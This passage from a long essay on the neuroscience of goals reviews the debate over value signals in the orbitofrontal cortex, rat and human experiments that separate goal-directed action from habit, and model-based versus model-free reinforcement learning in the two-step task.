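This may be weaker evidence against a special place for value than it first seems, because a mouse that gets water also licks, and licking moves much of the body. After a reward, activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues think that movement mattered more than anything abstract about the reward. To test this, they propose giving mice a reward that involves no movement, or comparing the same licking when the mouse is thirsty and when it has had enough. The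 human players in the study by Vickery and colleagues did not lick for their rewards, so licking cannot explain that result, but winning also makes people more alert, which might.

Both surveys are also limited for step 2 because they concern outcomes. A brain that learns from results might well signal them everywhere, much as gradient descent sends corrections to every parameter of a network. In the 2025 study, all the mice worked for water in the same way and their goal never changed, so the map cannot show whether a signal for the goal would be as widespread as the signal for success.

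### Codes that depend on the alternatives

Hayden and Niv (2021) go further and question whether cells in the orbitofrontal cortex signal value at all. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, they argue that neither this region nor any other part of the brain normally uses a common currency to make choices, though they accept that people can work out values when they need to. They use a demanding definition of value, a single number that reflects an item's worth, applies to goods of every kind, and belongs to the option itself rather than to its rank among the options.

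Hayden and Niv's first argument concerns a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, which started this line of research. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex responded more to a better reward than to a worse one. But their response to reward B was low when the alternative was the better reward A and high when it was the worse reward C. A number for how good B is should not depend on what else is available. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the cells signal a preference, "better than the other one", and that the comparison has already taken place. If so, the cells cannot be the source of the numbers being compared.

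Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the same result differently. A cell can only fire so fast, and the goods an animal chooses between may be worth very little on one occasion and a great deal on another. So the cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer, as the eye adjusts to bright and dim light. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, a study of offer value cells in monkeys, describes the rule: the firing rate is a linear function of value, with a slope that shrinks as the range grows. In symbols,

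$$r = r_0 + k\,\frac{V}{\Delta V}$$

where *V* is the value of the offer, ΔV is the range of values that this juice has had recently, and *r*₀ and *k* are constants of the cell.

Suppose grape offers have ranged from 0 to 10 and apple offers from 0 to 4, in the same units. A grape offer worth 4 will drive the grape cells to 40% of their range of firing rates, and an apple offer worth 2 will drive the apple cells to 50% of theirs. If the brain compared only these two rates, the monkey would choose the apple, which is worth half as much. The experiments in that study indicate that changing the range does not alter the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage in the brain must correct for it. An investigator would have to make the same correction to read a value from these cells, just as she had to learn each fly's offset before she could read its heading.

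The explanations differ in how quickly the cells' response should change. If the cells signal a preference, their response should change as soon as the alternative changes, whereas adaptation should take a while. In one study, full adaptation required at least 10 to 20 trials. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for a whole block of trials, which leaves plenty of time to adapt. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) instead offered three juices in pairs and mixed the pairs from trial to trial. The cells for a given juice typically responded in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. This favours adaptation, at least for offer value cells in that task.

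Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this property menu invariance and connect it with consistent choice. If each good has a value that does not depend on the alternatives, then an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, because A has a higher value than B and B has a higher value than C. Anyone who has the first two preferences but chooses C over A cannot be following a fixed set of values. Hayden and Niv point out that people sometimes choose in such circles, and do so reliably, when they follow certain rules of thumb.

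Some results fit the preference reading better. When researchers show a monkey two offers one after the other, activity during the second offer follows the difference between the two values. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in many orbitofrontal cells. Hayden and Niv add that the response to the first offer contains information about how likely the monkey is to choose that offer, not only about its value. The more of the activity reflects the comparison, the less reason there is to think that the area measures value, although a brain that chose by comparing values would need to represent both.

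### Mixed cells and a missing test

Hayden and Niv's second argument concerns the cells that carry the signal. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Many respond to several things at once, such as the kind of reward, the action that gets it and the chance of getting it. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and it seems to be typical of the prefrontal cortex.

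Mixed selectivity alone does not show that value is inseparable from the other signals, since an investigator could still read the goal from the two mixed nerve cells in the earlier example. But Hayden and Niv suggest that the population as a whole may represent which reward or picture the monkey is looking at, rather than its value. An experiment usually has only a few rewards or pictures, so by chance some cells will respond most to the best one and least to the worst, and will look like value cells.

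They illustrate the problem with an experiment that Rich and Wallis published in 2016. Monkeys learned pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, with two pictures for each amount. The researchers trained a program to tell the four amounts apart from the activity of many orbitofrontal cells at once, and it did better than chance. But the program could have done this by learning the activity pattern for each picture, without any scale on which 0.10 lies between 0.05 and 0.18.

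Hayden and Niv propose a test based on the fact that quantities, unlike labels, can be added. The monkey would see two pictures together, each worth 0.05 millilitres, in a combination it has never seen. If the cells represent value in a common currency, their activity should resemble the activity for one picture worth 0.10 millilitres. If they represent the pictures, there is no reason to expect this. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

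Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes related experiments in which monkeys chose between bundles containing different amounts of two kinds of reward. When a monkey chose two different bundles equally often, single cells responded to them similarly, and they responded more strongly to a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one reward. This is good evidence that the cells combine the parts of an offer. However, a signal for "how much I prefer this" would behave in the same way, because the researchers used the monkey's preferences to work out which bundles were equally good. The addition test has the advantage that the amounts of juice are known beforehand. A negative result from that test would be harder to interpret than a positive one, since two pictures on a screen also differ from one picture in ways that have nothing to do with juice.

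Hayden and Niv think that experimenters cannot, even in principle, show that a cell tracks value and not preference. Experimenters learn what something is worth to an animal by watching it choose, so if its preferences differed from the value, they would no longer know what the value was. There are partial ways round this. People come to prefer things to which an experimenter merely draws their attention, although the things are no better than before. A signal for economic worth should not change when this happens, but activity in the areas associated with value does.

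### Learning what to do directly

Hayden and Niv describe several ways the brain could choose without comparing values. For example, someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are similar. In laboratory studies where people can uncover facts about their options one at a time, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next. That would be an odd way to work out a total value for each option.

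Honeybees also choose a nest without needing to add up each site's total value. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects, but each scout checks only three or four and judges even those poorly. A scout that finds a site good enough advertises it to the others, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until the swarm settles on one site. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with the quality of the site, even though no bee has evaluated the whole site.

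The alternative that Hayden and Niv favour comes from reinforcement learning. A learner can store a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value, but it can also learn a policy directly. In the actor-critic method, a part called the critic tracks how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over whatever the learner tends to do there. After each action, the learner compares the reward with that expectation. A second part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat the action if the reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

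Suppose that four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that begins by trying all four equally often will come to expect 2.25 drops:

$$\frac{1+2+3+3}{4} = 2.25$$

The action that yields 2 drops is then a small disappointment (2 − 2.25 = −0.25), so the learner chooses it less often, even though 2 drops of juice are a good outcome. The actions that yield 3 drops are better than expected (+0.75), so the learner chooses them more often. As it does, its expectation rises towards 3 and the surprises fade. Small accidents, such as trying the third action slightly more often than the fourth, can lead the learner to favour one of them. Hayden and Niv note that the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

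Those weights produce the best possible behaviour, but they no longer show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. Even partway through, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. Someone who recorded them would find that they rise roughly with the amount of juice, and might report a value signal.

Hayden and Niv cite two experiments that fit this account. In one, by Li and Daw, participants saw after each choice what both options would have paid. Their behaviour, and signals in the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as a learner would if it were learning only which one to pick. In the other, by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. When later offered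 the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one that lost money. A policy would favour that option because it had been the right choice in its own pair, but a sensible record of values would not.

Policy learning still needs a common scale. The critic has to express juice, money and effort in the same units to compute whether an outcome was better than expected, and Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning requires this. But the scale is used only to train the learner, much as reward trains a network, and plays no part in the choice itself. A brain that worked only in this way would resemble the key-collecting agent that follows walls and grabs whatever keys it sees. Its behaviour would have an aim, but no part of it would use that aim to choose actions. People can also think about outcomes they have never experienced,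 so the human brain probably does not work only in this way.

### Switching the cells off and on

Recordings cannot show whether the brain uses a signal, so researchers have to interfere with the signal to find out. Older evidence came from brain damage. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, monkeys with lesions in the central orbitofrontal cortex fail to adjust their choices after eating their fill of one food, but they can still remember, learn to tell things apart and follow rules. People with orbitofrontal damage are more likely than healthy people to make circular choices among foods, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. However, the monkeys' basic food preferences survive the damage, so at least some likes and dislikes do not depend on this area.

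Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Orbitofrontal Inactivation Dissociates Devaluation-Sensitive Behavior and Economic Choice*, gave rats a version of the juice task with flavoured food pellets. Using light to silence the lateral orbitofrontal cortex during the task didn't change the rats' choices, but it did impair their response to a food that had lost its value. In a 2020 follow-up, the group found that silencing the area affected choices only while a pair of foods was new to the rats. This is roughly what Hayden and Niv would predict, since a rat may need to work out what it likes at first and can then rely on a policy.

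Rats may differ from monkeys here. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already pointed out that orbitofrontal cells in rodents seem not to combine amount and delay into one signal, and that the area may not correspond closely to the one in primates. However, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that mice have the same groups of cells as monkeys, and that silencing the area made the animals' choices erratic.

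The best evidence for the value account comes from stimulation in monkeys. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed a weak electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while two juices were on offer. Cells for the two juices lie intermingled, so the current excites both groups, but range adaptation means it should raise the value of one juice more than the other. In the earlier example, the monkey's grape offers range from 0 to 10 and its apple offers from 0 to 4. If the current raises all firing by a tenth of the cells' range, it adds the equivalent of 1 unit of value for grape but only 0.4 for apple. The monkey should therefore shift towards the juice with the wider range, and the monkeys in the experiment did. A stronger current made choices more random.

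This result is hard to explain if the cells merely register a choice made elsewhere in the brain. It is also hard to explain if they encode only which offer is preferred, since that gives no reason for the range to matter. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disturb the comparison of two offers without changing their values, which suggests that the same area both assigns values and compares them.

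The causal work makes it likely that monkeys choosing between juices use numbers for the value of each juice. It does not show that the same numbers are used to choose between juice and company, or between a cigarette and a long life. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* also acknowledges in its introduction that other studies find value signals in many parts of the brain. The current did not give the monkeys a new goal, since they wanted juice throughout. It made one juice count for more in the choice, which corresponds to changing a score in the chess engine.

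### Signals for the task at hand

Research on the prefrontal cortex comes closer to studying goals in the proper sense, and it contains the strongest evidence against step 2. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked people in a scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared several seconds later. Participants then picked their answer from four options whose positions they could not predict, so they could not prepare a particular finger movement while they waited. From the pattern of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the wait, a program identified the chosen task 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

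This is a reading test with a real goal, because the person has not yet seen the numbers or done anything, so the signal is about what she means to do. But the researchers had to train the program on each participant's own scans, and it only had to distinguish two tasks they had chosen in advance. To read from Ana's brain that she wants to stop smoking, an investigator would need to know which other goals to compare it with. The accuracy is also modest, and because nobody altered the brain pattern, the study does not show whether changing it would have made someone who intended to subtract add instead.

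Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*, showed people two rapid, side-by-side streams of letters and digits and asked them to read out the letters on one side. Late in each trial a plus or minus sign appeared, meaning that they should now watch the right side (plus) or the left side (minus). Some people ignored the sign and carried on as before, although they could state the rule. Duncan and colleagues call this goal neglect. They found it in patients with frontal lobe damage and also in healthy people, mainly those with low scores on tests of general intelligence.

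In goal neglect, people can recite a rule they are supposed to follow and still disregard it. Remembering a rule is therefore different from being guided by it, and step 2 has to allow for this kind of separability.

But the study also counts against a neat division between goals and abilities. Duncan and colleagues argue that the frontal machinery that keeps goals in force is a large part of what intelligence tests measure. If so, damage to it that removed a person's goals would also make her worse at almost everything new, because solving an unfamiliar problem depends on keeping track of what one is trying to do at each stage.

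Patient EVR is an apparent counterexample. Eslinger and Damasio described him in 1985, in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*. He was a successful accountant in his thirties when surgeons removed a tumour and with it much of the orbital and lower medial frontal cortex on both sides. Afterwards his intelligence scores were well above average and his memory was good, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, could not keep a job and divorced twice. To choose a restaurant, he might spend hours discussing the menus, seating and atmosphere, and drive past each place to see how busy it was. In a later study he could list many sensible ways of handling an awkward social situation, but said he still wouldn't know what to do.

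EVR kept his knowledge and most of his abilities but could no longer use them to run his life. No particular goal had disappeared, although his case looks like a result of the removal test. He still wanted a job, a marriage and dinner. He seems to have lost the ability to settle on one option and stay with it, so his case resembles the cut wire between the thermostat and the boiler more than a missing set point. The damage was also in the region where Bartra and colleagues later found the most consistent value signals, so it is unclear whether he had trouble with goals or with values.

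### How a goal changes what things are worth

There may be a reason for the overlap. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose that the brain works in two phases with different standards of value. While a person is selecting a goal, she compares many possibilities and their drawbacks. Once she has committed to one, she judges things mainly by whether they bring it closer. Before Ana decided to quit, she might have compared a life without cigarettes to the pleasure of smoking. Now that she has decided, she compares nicotine gum with patches. O'Reilly and colleagues add that it is easier to reason backwards from a goal than to work out the consequences of every available action. Their account is a computational model with predictions, so it explains existing findings but is not yet independent evidence.

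In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Holton, Grohn and colleagues tested something very like the second phase. Participants worked step by step towards a goal and could switch to a better one at any point, but lost their progress if they did. They tended to persist for too long. While pursuing a goal, they became less sensitive to how good the alternatives were but remained sensitive to changes in their current goal. Among 30 people in a scanner, those with more goal-related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) at the outset were more committed and paid more attention to things relevant to the goal.

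The researchers also tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex gave up goals more readily, and they did better at the task because most people hold on to goals for too long. They could evidently still understand the task, make progress and compare options. This is the best evidence among these studies that a person's commitment to goals can be weakened while other abilities remain. However, the difference was in how strongly the patients stuck to goals of any kind, and the researchers did not replace one goal with another.

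If committing to a goal changes how much a person values the alternatives, then values are not a fixed input that determines goals. A pure value signal would also be harder to find, because an option's value would depend on what the person is doing when it is measured. Activity in a region that appears to hold a goal may instead reflect an increase in the value of everything relevant to that goal.

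### What step 2 may claim

Step 2 is false if it means that the brain never holds a goal in a form that an investigator could read or alter. The fly's steering circuit is evidence against it, and in people a program can detect which task someone has privately chosen.

Neuroscientists have found no store in the brain that holds a person's goals in general, separately from her knowledge and abilities. The regions that matter most for current goals are also involved in value, attention and reasoning, and damage to them affects how firmly a person holds to her goals rather than which goals she has. Researchers still disagree about whether a single scale underlies all choices. The stimulation experiments make such a scale plausible for choices about juice, but it would rank the options without containing the standard used to rank them.

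Ana's case also differs from the experiments in how long the goal lasts and what it concerns. A participant's intention to subtract lasts a few seconds and concerns one of two tasks. Ana's goal has lasted for weeks, so it cannot consist of ongoing activity of the kind that Haynes and colleagues decoded. Perhaps she keeps it in memory, alongside the location of the pharmacy, and it becomes active in her prefrontal cortex when something reminds her of it. Her long-term goal would then be a piece of stored information like many others, and it might be possible to remove it without removing anything else. No experiment has come close to testing this.

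Step 2 should therefore read: *as far as anyone knows, the brain has no separate store for long-term goals such as Ana's.* This version reports only that researchers haven't found a store, so step 3 is uncertain too. People are still a possible but unproven counterexample to the claim that all goals need a store, and an opponent can reasonably reply that the store exists but the tools are too crude to detect it.

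## Goal-directed action and habit

Researchers can test whether an action serves a goal without knowing where the brain keeps the goal, by changing something about the action's outcome and seeing whether the action changes too. Psychologists developed this method with rats that press a lever for food. A hungry rat pressing a lever looks as if it is trying to get food, but it could also be pressing out of habit.

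The rat may press the lever because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants food now. Its action is then goal-directed. Alternatively, past food rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, making the pressing a habit, much as a buzzing phone makes people reach for their pockets. As long as the lever keeps producing food and the rat stays hungry, nobody can tell the two apart by watching.

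### Two ways to change the outcome

An experimenter can lower the outcome's value (outcome devaluation) or break the connection between the action and the outcome (contingency degradation).

The connection is a difference between two probabilities. Suppose that a rat has a 50% chance of getting a pellet in any minute in which it presses the lever, and no chance in a minute in which it doesn't. Then

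$$\Delta P = P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{no press}) = 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$$

If the experimenter also drops free pellets in half of the minutes without a press, ΔP falls to zero. The rat likes pellets as much as before, but it gains nothing by pressing. If it was pressing to get pellets, it should press less. A habit should be slower to change, because the lever, the movement and the food still occur together.

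### Rats that no longer like the food

Outcome devaluation is the standard test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Adams and Dickinson developed. An experimenter trains hungry rats to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, she then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with lithium chloride, which makes them feel sick. She then returns them to the lever and counts their presses, but gives them no food.

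*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, a study of inflammation and habit learning, describes one such experiment. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar solution could drink it freely for 30 minutes a day on three days. Each day, half of them were injected with lithium chloride, which made them sick, and the other half with salt water. The researchers then gave every rat two ten-minute sessions with the lever and no sugar. Both groups had the same lever training, so if the rats that had been made sick pressed less, it was because of what they had learned about the sugar.

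The experimenter withholds the sugar in the final step because a rat that tasted it after pressing could learn that pressing now leads to something disgusting. It could then stop for that reason alone, without any idea of what it was pressing for. Without the sugar, the rat never tastes something disgusting after pressing the lever. To stop, it has to combine two facts that it learned separately, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is disgusting.

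The experimenter must also check that the rats have gone off the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* did this by letting the rats press for the reward again for 15 minutes, the day after the test. *Stimulus control of habits* shows a habit in an experiment that included both steps. The rats that had been sick ate far fewer pellets than the others, but they pressed just as much while no pellets came. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less. They had disliked the pellets all along, but this did not affect their pressing until a pellet arrived.

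De Wit and colleagues summarize animal research showing that after moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers has been devalued, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Dickinson and colleagues were the first to show this change. It suggests that an action can begin by serving a goal and become a habit, even though the lever pressing looks the same to an observer throughout training.

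Practice does not always have this effect, and the reward schedule matters. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available every so often, say every ten seconds on average, so a rat that presses ten times in that period gets about as much as one that presses twice. On a ratio schedule, every extra press brings the next reward closer. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control on ratio schedules appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol after drinking some beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions, though some individuals became less sensitive to the earlier drinking over time and others more. Rats that can choose between two responses during training also tend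 to stay goal-directed. Habits therefore seem to need practice in which the animal has only one response available and gains little by repeating it more often.

### Two regions of the striatum

The value signals described in the previous section are carried by the lower part of the striatum. The upper part has an inner and an outer region, which do different jobs. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, a review, reports that rats with damage to the inner region (the dorsomedial striatum) develop habits early, while rats with damage to the outer region (the dorsolateral striatum) stay goal-directed even after extended training. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, disrupting the chemical messenger dopamine in the outer region is enough to prevent habits.

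Each lesion spares the kind of control that the other destroys, so the two kinds must depend at least partly on different tissue. If only one lesion had an effect, it might just make rats worse at whatever is more difficult. The division may fade with extended training, though. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) recorded from both regions in rats and reported this result in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*.

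A rat with damage to the inner region can still press a lever, but its pressing no longer reflects what it wants. The lesion stops the rat's present wants, whatever they are, from influencing the action, rather like cutting the wire between the thermostat and the boiler. It does not remove a particular goal, such as getting sugar, so the removal test only appears to succeed here.

### Attempts to create habits in people

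In human versions of the test, people press keys to earn snacks. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a study by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions that earned different foods. The researchers then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more of it. In a later test without rewards, participants cut back on the action that had earned that food. Activity in a lower part of the orbitofrontal cortex was also weaker for this action than for the other, which fits the earlier evidence that signals in this area track a food's current value.

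These participants had received only moderate training. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) tested whether more practice would produce habits by training 16 people for one day and 15 for three days. Abstract pictures showed which key would earn which snack. After eating one snack until they were tired of it, the one-day group pressed less for it, but the three-day group kept pressing. Activity in the posterior putamen, part of the outer striatum, increased with practice. For years this was the only experiment in which practice had made healthy people less sensitive to devaluation.

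De Wit and colleagues tried to get the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016.

| What participants did | Participants | Amounts of practice compared | Did more practice produce habits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No |
| Pressed foot pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No |
| Pressed keys for coins, with one second to respond in the test | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | No |
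| Pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No |

In the shock experiment, a white square on the left of the screen signalled a shock to the left wrist, which participants could avoid by pressing the left pedal. The right side worked the same way. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Participants' responses fell by 74% on that side and by 2% on the other. People who had practised for 33 trials per signal were not significantly worse at adjusting than people who had practised for two. In the noise experiment, the most practised group, if anything, adjusted slightly better than the middle group.

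The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure, in New York and Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, participants who had practised for three days were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to, but their presses still depended on what they wanted. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy scanner, and De Wit and colleagues mention that this may have put them under stress and made habits more likely. They also mention that the training in their own experiments may have been too short.

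Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, then ran the snack experiment in several laboratories. In their planned analysis, people again cut back on the devalued snack to a similar extent after short and long training. But in an unplanned analysis, most participants in both groups had hardly adjusted. The researchers suggested that one day of training is enough for the task to produce habits, and that people under more emotional stress are more prone to them. Gera and others later repeated the experiment in a scanner, with similar results.

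This explanation requires a habit to form fully in one short session, which is hardly a habit in the ordinary sense. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of M&Ms knows that she won't have to eat any more right away, and she may want some for later. In an older study, smokers who had just smoked kept working for cigarettes, presumably because they knew they would soon want another. Their behaviour looked like a habit but served a goal other than the one the experimenter had in mind.

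To avoid this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. Their 107 participants earned diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. After one or three days of training, participants learned from a message that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. They pressed much less for that item, regardless of how long they had trained. The researchers classed 71 participants as clearly sensitive to the change, 31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three. If the extra training had any effect, it made people better at adjusting.

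Participants who found the devalued item less unpleasant also tended to adjust less, but the correlation was not strong. It was 0.32, compared with 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits in those studies, but other causes, including real habits, could explain the rest.

Habits seem to show up when people have little time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants learned a response to each of four pictures, in one session or over four days. Then the correct responses to two of the pictures changed. People with more practice made more errors out of habit, but only when they had very little time to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the researchers had to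 exclude between a third and a half of participants, and they have not yet compared the task with other measures of habit.

In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained outside the laboratory with a game on their phones, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. Contingency degradation has been less successful. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that three days of practice made no detectable difference on that test, and concludes that the test may not be sensitive enough. Brain scanning may be more promising. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) point to the region that Tricomi and colleagues had identified.

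The most convincing evidence of habit in humans may come from a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite. At the cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more than people with a weaker habit, even when the popcorn was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no difference to how much stale popcorn they ate. Years of repetition probably build a stronger habit than three days of training at a keyboard. One diary study found that people take 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

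Someone who keeps pressing after devaluation may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test alone cannot distinguish the two. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, keep avoiding shocks that can no longer reach them. In one study, how well they adjusted depended on their knowledge of which response produced which outcome, not their knowledge of which response went with which picture. This suggests weak goal-directed control rather than strong habits.

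### Learned values and planned values

Computational neuroscientists have tried to measure both kinds of control at once, using two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the reward that followed. A model-based learner stores a model of what leads to what, and uses it to work out the value of an action when it has to choose.

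Model-free learning would explain why a habit survives devaluation. The stored value of pressing the lever is high because pressing used to bring sugar the rat liked, and it changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result. A model-based learner instead predicts that pressing will bring sugar, which it now finds disgusting. In an earlier theory of Daw's, the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain at the moment. Stored values need many repetitions to become reliable, so practice could shift the balance towards habit.

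In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which the two methods lead to different choices. A similar choice arises if you usually take the number 1 bus to the north side of town, but one day a diversion takes it to the south side, where you have an excellent lunch. Simply repeating what worked would lead you to take the number 1 again, while thinking about where the buses go would lead you to take the number 2, which normally goes south.

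In the experiment, 17 people made 201 pairs of choices each. They first chose between two symbols, L and R. L led to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen 30% of the time, and R did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each of which paid out with a probability that drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. The participants knew that each symbol usually led to one particular screen and that this would not change, but they had to learn which screen it was.

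Suppose that a participant currently expects all four second-stage options to pay out half the time, so that every option has a value of 0.5. She chooses L, unusually lands on the yellow screen, picks an option there and gets a reward of 1. The reward is 0.5 better than expected. The median participant had a learning rate of 0.42 at the second stage, so the value of the yellow option rises to

$$0.5 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

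The model-free method also credits L, because L came before the reward. The median learning rate at the first stage was 0.54, and a further number, λ, sets how much of a surprise at the end of the trial reaches back to the first choice. Its median was 0.57. The new model-free values are

$$Q_{MF}(L) = 0.5 + 0.54 \times 0.57 \times 0.5 \approx 0.65, \qquad Q_{MF}(R) = 0.5$$

The model-based method uses the probabilities of reaching each screen and the value of the best option there:

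$$Q_{MB}(L) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.71 \approx 0.56$$

$$Q_{MB}(R) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.71 \approx 0.65$$

So the model-free method favours L, and the model-based method favours R, because R is more likely to lead back to yellow. If L had led to green as usual and the reward had come there, both methods would have favoured L, so the two methods differ only after rare transitions.

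Daw and colleagues assumed that people combine the two values in fixed proportions:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{MB}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a)$$

A person with *w* = 1 plans every choice, and a person with *w* = 0 never does. The median *w* was 0.39. With that weight, L is worth about 0.62 to our participant and R about 0.56, so she leans towards L. How strongly she leans depends on a number β, which sets how consistently she picks the better option:

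$$P(L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(L) - Q(R))}}$$

With the median β of 5.19, she chooses L again 58% of the time. She would do so 69% of the time if she were purely model-free and 39% if she were purely model-based. These figures leave out people's general tendency to repeat their last choice. Researchers can learn almost nothing from a single trial, so they estimate *w* from the pattern over many trials.

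The real participants showed both patterns. Reward made 14 of the 17 more likely to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would. For 10 of the 17, this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which requires a model of the task. A mixture of the two methods explained their choices better than either alone.

### Doubts about the two systems

The estimate of *w* depends heavily on the task. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports an average of 0.63, which was no lower in people with a severe disorder. If *w* measured how much habit governs a person's life, we would not expect heavy drinkers to plan more than the volunteers in the 2011 study.

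One reason for low values of *w* is that planning earns participants little extra in the original task, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes. Suppose the best green option gives a reward 60% of the time and the best yellow option 50%. Then L leads to a reward 57% of the time and R 53%, so a participant who plans perfectly gains one extra reward, worth 20 pence, in 25 trials. People who don't plan for so little may still be able to plan when it matters.

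Someone who plans can also look as if she doesn't. Suppose our participant forgets that the probabilities are fixed. When L leads to yellow, she concludes that L now goes to yellow, and since yellow has just paid, she chooses L again. She is using a model, but the wrong one, and she makes the same choice as a model-free learner. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises another possibility in its title. A person might learn the two key presses as a single routine and repeat the whole routine when it pays.

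The link between model-free learning and habit is also weak. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free learning made no difference. In the phone experiment, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Perhaps habits do not contain values. Hayden and Niv cite a model by Miller and colleagues among theories of choice that do not use valuation. If a habit is only a link between a situation and a movement, repetition alone might strengthen it, whether or not the results are good.

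The brain signals for planning and model-free learning also overlap. The ventral striatum signals how much better or worse an outcome is than expected, and most researchers thought this signal was purely model-free. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected planning, and more so in people whose choices did. They suggest that the two methods may cooperate. Planning could train the system that later acts without planning, so that a person remembers conclusions she reached earlier by planning.

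The distinction between goal-directed action and habit can still hold despite these doubts. It rests on whether an action changes when its outcome changes, and the lesion studies show that the brain contributes differently to each. The doubts mainly concern the further claims that each has its own separate system and that a single number describes the balance between the two.

### Which of a person's actions serve a goal

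We usually attribute goals to a whole person or animal, but the devaluation test applies to one action at a time, so it can give different results for different actions of the same person. Ana would presumably switch from the patches to something that worked better, so buying them is goal-directed. Lighting a cigarette at a party may serve nothing she wants.

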